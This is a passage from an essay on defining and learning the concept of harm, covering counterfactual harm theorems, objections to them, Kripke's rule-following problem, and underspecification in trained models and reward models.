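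- Without treatment, a patient recovers if she is robust.
- On treatment 1, she recovers if she is robust or not resistant.
- On treatment 2, she recovers if she is not allergic.

We work out what would have happened to a patient otherwise by keeping her background factors fixed and changing only the treatment. A patient who dies on treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so she would also have died untreated. Treatment 1 therefore does no harm. A patient who is both allergic and robust dies on treatment 2 but would have lived without it. Such patients make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the total, so the harm of treatment 2 is 0.1. The two recovery rates are equal because treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would have died untreated (40% of all patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1).

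A trial cannot reveal this difference, because it never shows the same patient both with and without treatment. Recovery rates of 50% and 80% are compatible with any overlap between robust and allergic patients. The 20% of patients who die under treatment 2 would all have lived without it if every allergic patient were robust, and would all have died anyway if none were. From the recovery rates alone, the harm of treatment 1 could also be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. We know it is 0 only because we also know that treatment 1 has no effect on the patients it doesn't cure.

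### From harm to an objective

When outcomes are uncertain, the formula for harm averages the person's loss of utility over the outcomes the default action might have had:

*h(a, x, y)* = Σ over *y\** of P(*Y*ā = *y\** | *a, x, y*) × max{0, *U(ā, x, y\*)* − *U(a, x, y)*}.

Here *a* is the action, *x* the context (such as the patient's medical history), *y* the actual outcome and *ā* the default action. *Y*ā is the outcome under the default, *y\** ranges over its possible values, and *U* is the utility of the person affected. The probability is conditional on what actually happened because the actual outcome is evidence about the background factors. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, the default is no treatment, and a patient has died on treatment 2. Her death shows that she was allergic but not whether she was robust. There is a 50% chance that she would have lived without treatment,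 so the harm to her is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die on treatment 2, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before.

The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, so anyone who maximizes expected utility will be indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore introduce the *harm-penalized utility*,

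*V* = *U* − *λh*,

where *λ* is the *harm aversion*. Treatment 1 has an expected value of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so any positive *λ* favours treatment 1.

An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximizes it can lead to a strictly harmful action.

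A *factual objective* *J(a, x, y)* depends only on the action *a*, the context *x* and the outcome *y* that occurred, never on what would have happened otherwise. Expected utility, financial cost and the usual rewards in reinforcement learning are all factual objectives. The harm-penalized utility isn't, because its harm term *h* depends on what the default action would have led to. The distinction is between objectives, so even a system with an excellent causal model could pursue a factual one.

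Penalizing risk is no substitute for penalizing harm. In another of the paper's examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. If the assistant maximizes expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. If it penalizes variance, it never makes the trade, however large the penalty, even though the trade can only leave Alice better off. With a large enough penalty, it cancels her investment. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if *λ* is above about 12, but below that it multiplies the investment by 20, just as the assistant that maximizes expected return does.

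### Theorems 2, 3 and 4

The theorems concern distribution shifts that change the background factors behind the outcome or the rule that produces it. The system may retrain on data from the new environment, but its objective stays the same.

Theorem 2 states that maximizing the expected harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful, for any environment, utility function and default action, as long as *λ* is positive. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm than the chosen one, it would have a higher value of *V* and would have been chosen instead. But a system can calculate *V* only if it has a causal model of the new environment, and the guarantee does not apply if that model is wrong.

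Theorems 3 and 4 assume *outcome dependence*. A person's utility is outcome dependent for a set of actions if, for any two of them, the best possible outcome of one is better for her than the worst possible outcome of the other. For a patient choosing between treatment and no treatment, this fails if, for example, she would rather die treated than survive untreated. Without outcome dependence, one action is at least as good as another whatever happens, so knowing the outcomes would not help in choosing between the two.

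- Theorem 3: if utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, there is a shift after which maximizing expected utility is strictly harmful.
- Theorem 4: if utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a shift after which maximizing it is strictly harmful.

To prove Theorem 4, Richens and colleagues construct environments in which each action's outcome statistics stay the same but the harm differs. They do this by changing how outcomes under one action overlap with outcomes under the default, much as we varied the overlap between allergy and robustness. Two actions have equal expected utilities, but the first is more harmful than the second in one environment and less harmful in another. A factual objective depends only on the outcome statistics, so it ranks the two actions the same way in both environments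 and allows the more harmful action in at least one of them. The argument also applies to a penalty on variance, which also depends only on outcome statistics.

### A learned reward that matches only in training

Developers might try to solve this problem by learning a reward from people who recognize harmful treatments. For example, clinicians who know about the allergy could penalize deaths on treatment 2 more heavily than deaths on treatment 1. Richens and colleagues consider this option and prove in Theorem 4 that it cannot work in every environment.

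The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from their paper. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for a recovery, 0 for a death on treatment 1 and −0.5 for a death on treatment 2. With *λ* = 1, the harm-penalized utility has the same values on the training cases, because the expected harm to a patient who dies on treatment 2 is 0.5.

Now suppose both manufacturers change their formulas so that the treatments swap mechanisms. Treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills the allergic 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest.

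| | Recovery rate | Expected harm | Learned reward | Harm-penalized utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, before the change | 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2, before the change | 80% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Treatment 1, after the change | 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Treatment 2, after the change | 80% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A system that pursues the learned reward continues to choose treatment 1, which now kills one in ten patients, and those who die would have lived without it. The system makes this choice because the reward penalizes a treatment name that used to refer to the harmful treatment and now refers to the harmless one. Retraining doesn't change this, because the recovery rates are the same in the new data as in the old.

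Clinicians could fix this case by revising their feedback once they understood the new formulas. Theorem 4 doesn't cover that fix, because it applies to fixed objectives and the revised feedback would give the system a new one. Clinicians could also record causes of death and penalize deaths from allergic reactions. The system would then switch to treatment 2 after the change, but this reward would also penalize the deaths of allergic patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. It is still a factual objective, so it would fail under some other shift.

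### The aripiprazole model

Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model from an earlier meta-analysis of randomized trials, which predicts how much a daily dose improves schizoaffective patients' symptoms. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With no drug as the default and a harm aversion of 100, the best dose is 17.3 mg. At another dose, the effect is 2% smaller and the expected harm is 90% lower.

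In absolute terms, the expected harm is small. With the paper's parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, while the average improvement is about 10.4 points. This is why it takes a harm aversion of 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. Richens and colleagues defend such a high value by arguing that medical interventions need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

Richens and colleagues then use the model to show how a reasonable factual objective can fail. In the original model, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so a system that penalizes variance chooses a lower and less harmful dose. In the shifted model, untreated patients' outcomes vary widely, and this added variation shrinks as the dose rises. They report that the risk-averse dose then has a smaller average effect than the utility-maximizing dose and causes more expected harm, however small the penalty on variance.

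This last result depends on how the sources of variation are related within a patient. It holds if a single background factor drives all of the variation, as in the paper's general formula for the harm of a dose. If the added variation is independent of how the patient responds to the drug, as in the paper's shifted model, the risk-averse dose is the less harmful one. Both versions predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so a trial that gives each patient one dose could not distinguish them. Anyone who wants to use the counterfactual objective instead faces the same difficulty.

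### Ties, defaults and the likelihood of a damaging shift

Richens and colleagues write that agents with factual objectives "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. Theorem 4 guarantees that a damaging shift exists for each objective, but it does not establish how likely that shift is or how much harm it would do. The shifts in the proof are also rather special, since they adjust the outcomes until several actions have exactly equal expected utility.

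Theorem 3 requires such a tie, because no action can do better than one that already maximizes expected utility. A system that accepts much more harm for a tiny gain in expected utility is therefore not strictly harmful on this definition, though many people would find it more worrying than one that breaks a tie badly. Other factual objectives can fail without a tie, as in the single-factor version of the aripiprazole shift.

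Theorem 4 also needs a restriction that its wording leaves out. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, and a system that maximizes it always takes the default. Since the default never does any harm on this definition, the objective is not strictly harmful in any environment. The proof avoids this case by restricting the system's choice to two non-default actions, or to one of them and a random mixture of the other with the default. The theorem is best read as showing that no factual objective reliably picks the less harmful of several departures from the default. This still matters in practice, because people rarely build a system just to take the default action.

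The result also assumes the counterfactual account of harm and a particular default, and both are open to the objections in the previous section. Changing the default can reverse which treatment counts as harmful. If treatment 2 is the standard treatment and serves as the default, its harm is zero. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have recovered on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8), so it is now the only harmful one. Two systems with different defaults could therefore choose different treatments, even if both maximize harm-penalized utility with the same *λ* and causal model.

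### Should the cause of a death matter?

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that minimizing the probability of counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis case, one sixth of untreated patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the rest with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form. Strong antibiotics make at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics make at most half worse off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics make at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would.

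The circle arises partly because the baseline changes between comparisons, and partly because the probability of harm counts small and large losses equally. The measure in the theorems weights losses by utility. With a fixed default, it gives each treatment a single number, so it cannot rank treatments in a circle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Researchers can estimate expected utility from a trial, but this definition makes treatments 1 and 2 equally harmless compared with no treatment. They point out that nobody can know in advance which patients a treatment will harm. A patient who does not know whether she is allergic has an 80% chance of recovery on either treatment, so if she cares only about survival, she seems to have no reason to prefer treatment 1. A doctor might still prefer treatment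 1 in order to avoid causing a death, which is a moral reason that the recovery rates do not reflect.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example in which that kind of preference seems absurd. A player must choose between two revolvers, each loaded with one bullet. One has six chambers and the other has seven, so the second is safer. If the six-chamber gun is the default and the outcomes with the two guns are independent, a player who switches to the seven-chamber gun has a 5/42 chance of dying when he would have lived, and a 6/42 chance of living when he would have died. For any *λ* above 0.2, the harm-penalized utility is higher for the more dangerous gun.

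Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the spin of the cylinder as part of the option, so that each gun gives the player a probability of survival instead of a fixed outcome. The utility then applies to those probabilities, and the safer gun no longer seems to harm anyone. On this approach, treatment 2 would presumably still be harmful if the allergy is a stable trait of the patient, but not if the reaction is pure chance. In a related approach, *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) rejects the assumption that hidden factors determine every outcome and generalizes structural causal models to work without it.

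*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends counterfactual utilities by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. In this example, about 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% would if released, yet it no longer seems absurd for a judge to choose release. This is a fair reply to the charge that such preferences are always irrational. It also suggests that a single value of *λ* will not suit every decision.

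### Estimating harm from data

Even someone who accepts the definition has to estimate a quantity that no one can observe directly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. The bound keeps a system's harm within a chosen limit, but it depends only on outcome statistics. It is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so a system that relied on it could not tell them apart.

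In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that narrows an expert's options to a short list of labels. The software does harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. They can estimate how often this happens by assuming that a shorter list containing the right answer never turns an expert's correct answer into a wrong one. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it is about how the same expert would answer under two different lists. A weaker assumption, about average success rates, can be tested but gives only bounds on how often the software does harm.

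*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends a harm penalty to sequences of decisions. In its introductory example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would. Using medication at the second stage instead lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. In real data, the harm rate depends on how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two options are correlated, which cannot be determined from the data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values for this correlation. Under their formula, if one option is better by one standard deviation on average and both vary equally, the harm rate is about 24% with no correlation and about 1% with a correlation of 0.9.

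In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) identify the counterfactual penalties that avoid this problem. When the recorded characteristics account for how people came to receive each option, data can determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of one option. A judge's regret at detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released has this form. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented does not, because it depends jointly on the outcomes of release and supervision. With three or more options, these sums can rank policies in ways that no factual loss can. The argument behind Theorem 4 still applies to them, though, because their expected values depend only on each option's separate outcome distribution, which is the same in every environment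 in the proof.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an outside observer who sees only a system's decisions and their results. The observer can bound the harm the system expects its decisions to cause, but usually cannot determine the exact amount. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and its developers want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they would lead the AI to prefer different treatments for these patients.

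## Why a finite set of examples fits many concepts

Developers teaching a system about harm can give it only a finite number of labelled cases. In the medical example, a learned reward matched the counterfactual objective on every training case but favoured the wrong treatment once the drugs changed. Philosophers argue generally that this can always happen, because any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. The argument is hard to fault, but its practical importance depends on which of these concepts learners actually acquire.

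### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed before a certain time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*, so a thing can be grue without ever changing colour. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims conflict about emeralds dug up after *t*.

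Grue looks suspicious because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*".

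Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein applies a similar idea to arithmetic. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so if she wants to go on using the word as before, perhaps she should answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, without questioning her memory or skill. He asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. If she cites a general instruction she learned at school, he asks what she meant by its words.

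For harm, the argument goes as follows.

1. A learner receives a finite set of cases, each labelled harmful or harmless.
2. A concept of harm also has to give verdicts on cases outside that set.
3. For any rule that fits the labels, another rule gives the same verdicts on the labelled cases and a different verdict on some other case.
4. More labelled cases only make the finite set larger, and a written explanation consists of words that the learner has to interpret.

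It follows that labels and explanations do not by themselves determine how the learner should judge new cases.

The third premise is easy to prove, since we can take any rule that fits and reverse its verdict on one unlabelled case. The number of rules that fit doubles with each kind of case missing from training. The comparisons in Rule A and Rule B give four kinds of case. If training covers only scratches and lunches, a rule can count each of the two missing kinds as harm or not, so four rules fit the data. They are Rule A, Rule B, a rule that requires a loss on both comparisons, and a rule that requires a loss on at least one. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of case, and if training covers 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules still fit, or about 17 million.

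Many of these rules are as strange as quus. Call an act *quarmful* if it happens before 2040 and leaves someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, or happens later and leaves her better off. In any dataset that exists today, the quarmful acts are the same ones that count as harmful under Rule B. A good reply to the argument should rule out quarm, but developers also need a reply that lets them choose between Rule A and Rule B.

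### Dispositions, naturalness and simplicity

Most replies accept the four premises and look for something besides examples and explanations that singles out one concept. An obvious candidate is the learner's dispositions, meaning what she would say about cases she has not seen. If she would call the slowed decline harmless, perhaps that makes it true that she uses Rule B.

Kripke's sceptic raises three problems for this reply. One is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so no one is disposed to add them correctly. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would never survive the journey. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there without changing its nature, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. The problem seems less serious for harm, because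 people can consider most of the cases that matter to them. It is also less serious for a trained network, because its weights fix an output for every possible input.

Errors are a bigger problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means, he is correctly computing some other function. Similarly, a judge who calls the doctor's treatment harmful could be misapplying Rule B or correctly applying Rule A. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. Critics reply that these conditions would have to rule out every deviant function, and that it is hard to see how they could without mentioning addition.

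The sceptic's remaining objection is that a person's dispositions show what she will say, not what she ought to say. This is probably the most important of the three objections for developers. They can find out a model's dispositions by running it, but they need some other standard to check those dispositions against.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another, and that more natural properties are more eligible to be what someone means. Quaddition is less eligible than addition because it is "worse by a disjunction". People can still intend to quadd, but they have to go out of their way to do it. Lewis applies the same idea to desires. We interpret a man as wanting a long life, even though everything he does might also fit wanting a long life unless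 he was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks.

This reply rules out quarm, whose definition includes an arbitrary date, but it helps little with Rule A and Rule B, since neither contains an arbitrary exception. It could even favour the wrong concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules, which is relatively natural, with being a cappuccino, which isn't. Harm may not be very natural either, in which case a learner that preferred natural properties might settle on tissue damage, which fits many of the same examples but leaves out theft. Boghossian also doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

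Appeals to simplicity have similar limits. Kripke and Crispin Wright point out that a speaker knows what she means by "plus" without working out which hypothesis best explains her past answers. James Shaw defends a related reply, that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good answers. But Rule A and Rule B are about equally regular, since each compares two levels of welfare. Rule A may even be easier to learn, because someone can observe how a patient was before the treatment but has to infer how she would have been without it. A preference for rules that are easier to learn would then imply that the doctor harmed her patient.

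Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact that settles which rule a person is following and appeals instead to a community whose members correct one another. John McDowell, who also applies ideas about rule-following to moral concepts, thinks the problem arises only if we assume that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it.

### The preferences of a learning method

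A training procedure returns one of the many models that fit the examples. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines a learning method's *inductive biases* as the properties that determine which model it returns. Learning anything general from examples requires these biases, which can come from the design of the network, the order of the examples, the point at which training stops and many other sources.

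An inductive bias explains why a learner ends up with one concept, but does not ensure that it is the one its teachers had in mind. In an example from Teney and colleagues, photographs of birds mostly show natural backgrounds and photographs of cars mostly show cities, so a model can label them correctly by the object or by the background. The model needs a bias towards shape to label a bird in a street scene correctly, but a bias towards colour or texture may be better for some other tasks, such as segmenting medical images. Choosing the right bias requires knowledge about the task that the data may not contain. For harm, this would include which baseline to use.

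Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to the evaluation of language models. They compare a model's training data to the woman's past sums, and argue that a good benchmark score cannot show which rule the model will follow on further cases. A benchmark of unusual cases doesn't solve the problem, because it only adds another finite set. They also consider *learning in the limit*, in which a learner may revise its hypothesis as examples keep arriving. For instance, it could assume that all acts of some kind are harmless, and drop that assumption at the first counterexample. They reply that this assumes "harmless" keeps the same meaning throughout, which the sceptic disputes.

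Their experiments use addition because everyone agrees on how it should continue. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94% of new sums of that size right, 0.1% of sums with 16 or 17 digits, and none with 18 or 19. They trained another, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers with up to 20 digits, and it got no sums right with 21 to 24 digits. When they gave it extra information about which digits line up in a column, it got 73% right at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. The extra information changed how the model extended its examples, but did not include the procedure for adding or carrying.

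Barman and colleagues also gave existing models an explicit procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90, so a right answer was poor evidence that it had followed the procedure. In another test, models solved a school mathematics problem, wrote a general formula for it and applied their formula to a similar problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved the new problems directly at almost the same rate, 92% and 90%, but when they had to use their own formulas, the rates were 87% and 72%.

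These results show that similar scores can come from different procedures, but they are weaker evidence about which concept a model has. People also make more mistakes when they add very long numbers, and we don't conclude that they mean quus rather than plus. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can apply the rule. They also tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

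### Learners that finitely many cases pin down

A finite set of cases does settle the rule for one kind of learner, as He and Wu (2027) prove in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. When this learner decides what to do, it can read only coincidences, the current input symbol, an internal state from a finite set, and stored records from a finite set. A *coincidence* is the answer to whether two things agree, and it has the same few possible values however long the input is. The learner can't read *coordinates*, which are quantities, such as a position, a count or a time, that keep taking new values as inputs get longer.

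The main example is reversing a string of symbols. One learner stores each symbol under its position and looks up the positions in reverse order. If it has trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, its training doesn't determine what it will do at position 41. Another learner moves a counter up as it receives the string and down as it produces the output. It never reads the number on the counter, and uses the counter only to look up the input it received when the counter last had its current value. This learner can be in only eight different situations, and all of them occur with strings of length 2.

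The theorem has a negative and a positive part. If a learner reads a coordinate while answering, then for every training size it has a twin that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but differently on some longer input. If a learner reads only what the restriction allows, then every task has a size *N* such that any learner of this kind that is correct on all inputs up to *N* is correct on every input its memory can hold. The positive part holds because finitely many situations allow only finitely many rules, and each wrong rule fails on some input of finite size, so *N* can be the largest of those sizes.

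*N* depends on how many internal states the learner has. A learner with more states than it needs could count through short inputs and change its answers when the count ran out, which would make its rule similar to quus. In one experiment, He and Wu trained a restricted learner only on strings of up to five symbols. After they enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

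Rule A and Rule B come close to meeting this restriction. Each depends on whether one level of welfare is below another, and the answer is either yes or no whether someone loses a dollar or a leg. "Below" is not a coincidence on He and Wu's definition, because it doesn't test whether two things agree. But their proof only requires the number of possible situations to be finite, and a learner that uses only the two comparisons can distinguish just four. One correctly labelled example of each would determine its rule. This learner couldn't learn quarm, because it never uses the date.

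But the theorem requires correct answers on all inputs up to a certain size, and scratches and lunches cover only two of the four situations. The restriction makes a finite set of cases sufficient in principle, but only if the set includes the right cases.

Most realistic concepts of harm also depend on more than these two comparisons. To learn the level of a default utility from examples, a system has to take levels of welfare as input, and these can have values that were not in its examples. The same is true of the severity of an injury, its probability and the number of people affected. New cases of harm also tend to differ from old ones in kind, whereas new cases in He and Wu's tasks are only longer. A learner with only the two comparisons could not represent what is special about the heart attack that came just before the cannonball. Before any system can compare levels of welfare, it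 has to work them out from an ordinary description of what happened, and it would have to learn to do this from finitely many examples too.

### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers have found a practical version of the same problem. A *training pipeline*, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, normally looks for a model *f* with a low expected error on the training distribution *P*:

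*R*(*f*) = the average of *loss*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over cases *x* with labels *y* from *P*.

Developers estimate this error on *held-out data*, which comes from the same distribution as the training data but is not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. These models may behave differently on other data. Developers cannot distinguish them by held-out error, so arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, can determine which model the pipeline returns.

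D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and one image classifier came to rely on the marks. The marks may have reflected information that was not in the image, in which case the most accurate model on that data would have had to use them. Every copy of such a model should have the same fault. With underspecification, a model with the right structure may score as well as the faulty ones, and identically trained copies can have different faults.

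D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, and giving the copies a *stress test*, a set of inputs that probes a particular aspect of their behaviour. If the copies score alike on held-out data but differently on the stress test, the pipeline is underspecified. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They also mention stress tests that change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should.

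### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him", but "You have never outwitted me" doesn't follow from "You outwitted me" because it contradicts it. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

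On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test on which shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever all of its words appear in the other, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies behaved similarly in five of the test's six main categories. In the sixth, where all the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the copies ranged from 5% to 55%. On sentences that merely swap subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

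Like Rule A and Rule B, the word-overlap shortcut and real entailment agree on most familiar examples and disagree on unusual ones. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the copies into two groups, one that used syntactic features and one that treated sentences more or less as collections of words. It also reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The label "syntactic" slightly overstates what the better group could do, since even the best copies were only modestly better than chance in the difficult category.

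McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that a network with weak inductive biases is about equally likely to learn. In earlier work, McCoy and others trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two generalizations. In some types, every copy learned the same generalization, while in others, different copies strongly favored different ones. A strong enough bias can therefore make copies agree, but possibly on the wrong rule.

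Teney and colleagues deliberately look for different models that fit the same data. They train several models together and penalize them for relying on the same features. In a task of answering questions about pictures, three of their models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while using different visual clues. The method can show that a dataset fits more than one model, but someone still has to decide which model has learned the intended task.

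### Ten reward models

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. If reward models vary as much as the copies of BERT, the concept of harm a language model learns could depend partly on chance.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained with the same settings on about 50,000 preference pairs, including some from datasets about harmless and safe answers. The models scored answers to four sets of test questions, one about safety. Their scores for the same answer often differed a good deal, with a median variance above 3.8 on every set. The gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied across models, so the differences were not just a constant added to each model's scores.

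The ten share almost everything, although Banerjee and colleagues describe them as independently trained. The researchers trained one model, froze it, and fitted ten small scoring layers on top, with 20,480 adjustable numbers in total. All ten layers read the same internal features, so the experiment could not reveal the kind of difference that separated the copies of BERT. The layers also trained for only half a pass through the data, and some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. Layers with different scores can also make the same choices. For example, two layers would always prefer the same answer if one's scores were exactly twice the other's.

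The variation still affected the language models trained on these scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, on the average of the ten scores. According to a larger reward model used as the standard, 29% of the copies were no better than GPT-2 had been before this training. When the training method discouraged large changes on answers where the ten scores disagreed, the figure fell to 5%. This method cannot help if all ten scoring layers follow Rule A, because their agreement would look like certainty.

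### More data, larger models and realistic rivals

It is less clear whether larger models or broader data reduce the spread. Teney and colleagues argue that scaling up data and architectures cannot by itself supply knowledge about the task that the data lacks. In tests by Barman and colleagues, Qwen3-32B usually did better than Qwen3-8B. But when the numbers in the word problems became much larger, Llama-3.1-70B applied its own formulas correctly only 2% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, so size alone did not determine accuracy. These tests compared different models, so they do not measure how much copies of a single large model would differ.

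Broader data should help when it includes cases on which rival concepts disagree. A few labelled examples of doctors who slow a patient's decline could provide evidence against Rule A that another million examples of scratches could not. A large language model whose pretraining data included such doctors may be able to apply both Rule A and Rule B when someone spells them out. Its later training then determines which rule it uses when an instruction contains the word "harm" without defining it. The same ambiguity can affect the goals the model pursues.

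No amount of data would satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but the sceptic's argument applies to nurses as much as to machines, and hospitals hire nurses without proof that they don't mean quarm by "harm". People seem to have similar enough biases that nobody acquires such a concept, and they can correct one another when an unfamiliar case comes up. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark tests a model only against a fixed record of past judgements. Developers could come closer to the way people correct one another by continuing to correct a model after deployment, although in medicine the first correction might come after a patient has died.

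The realistic worry is that a sensible learner could prefer a rival concept of harm. The copies of BERT had the same design, pretraining and examples, yet some relied on word overlap much more than others. A person and a language model have far less in common, apart from the human writing that the model learned from, so similar verdicts on familiar cases are weak evidence that they would agree about the slowed decline. Developers can use philosophers' disputes about baselines, preemption and bad states to find rival concepts and add labelled cases on which those concepts differ, but only for differences that someone has thought of.

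## Whether harm can be learned without sharing human concerns

Adding labelled cases on which rival concepts differ helps only if the learner can generalize correctly from them to new ones. In 1981 John McDowell questioned whether anyone could do this for a moral concept just by observing what people apply it to. For example, there may be no way to say what the acts people call cruel have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty. If harm is like this, a learner with no grasp of what people care about could memorize every past verdict and still misjudge new cases.

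### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers usually present McDowell's argument in terms of *thick concepts*, a label that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness. Someone who calls an act selfish is normally saying that it was bad in some way and that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. *Thin* concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate with little or no description.

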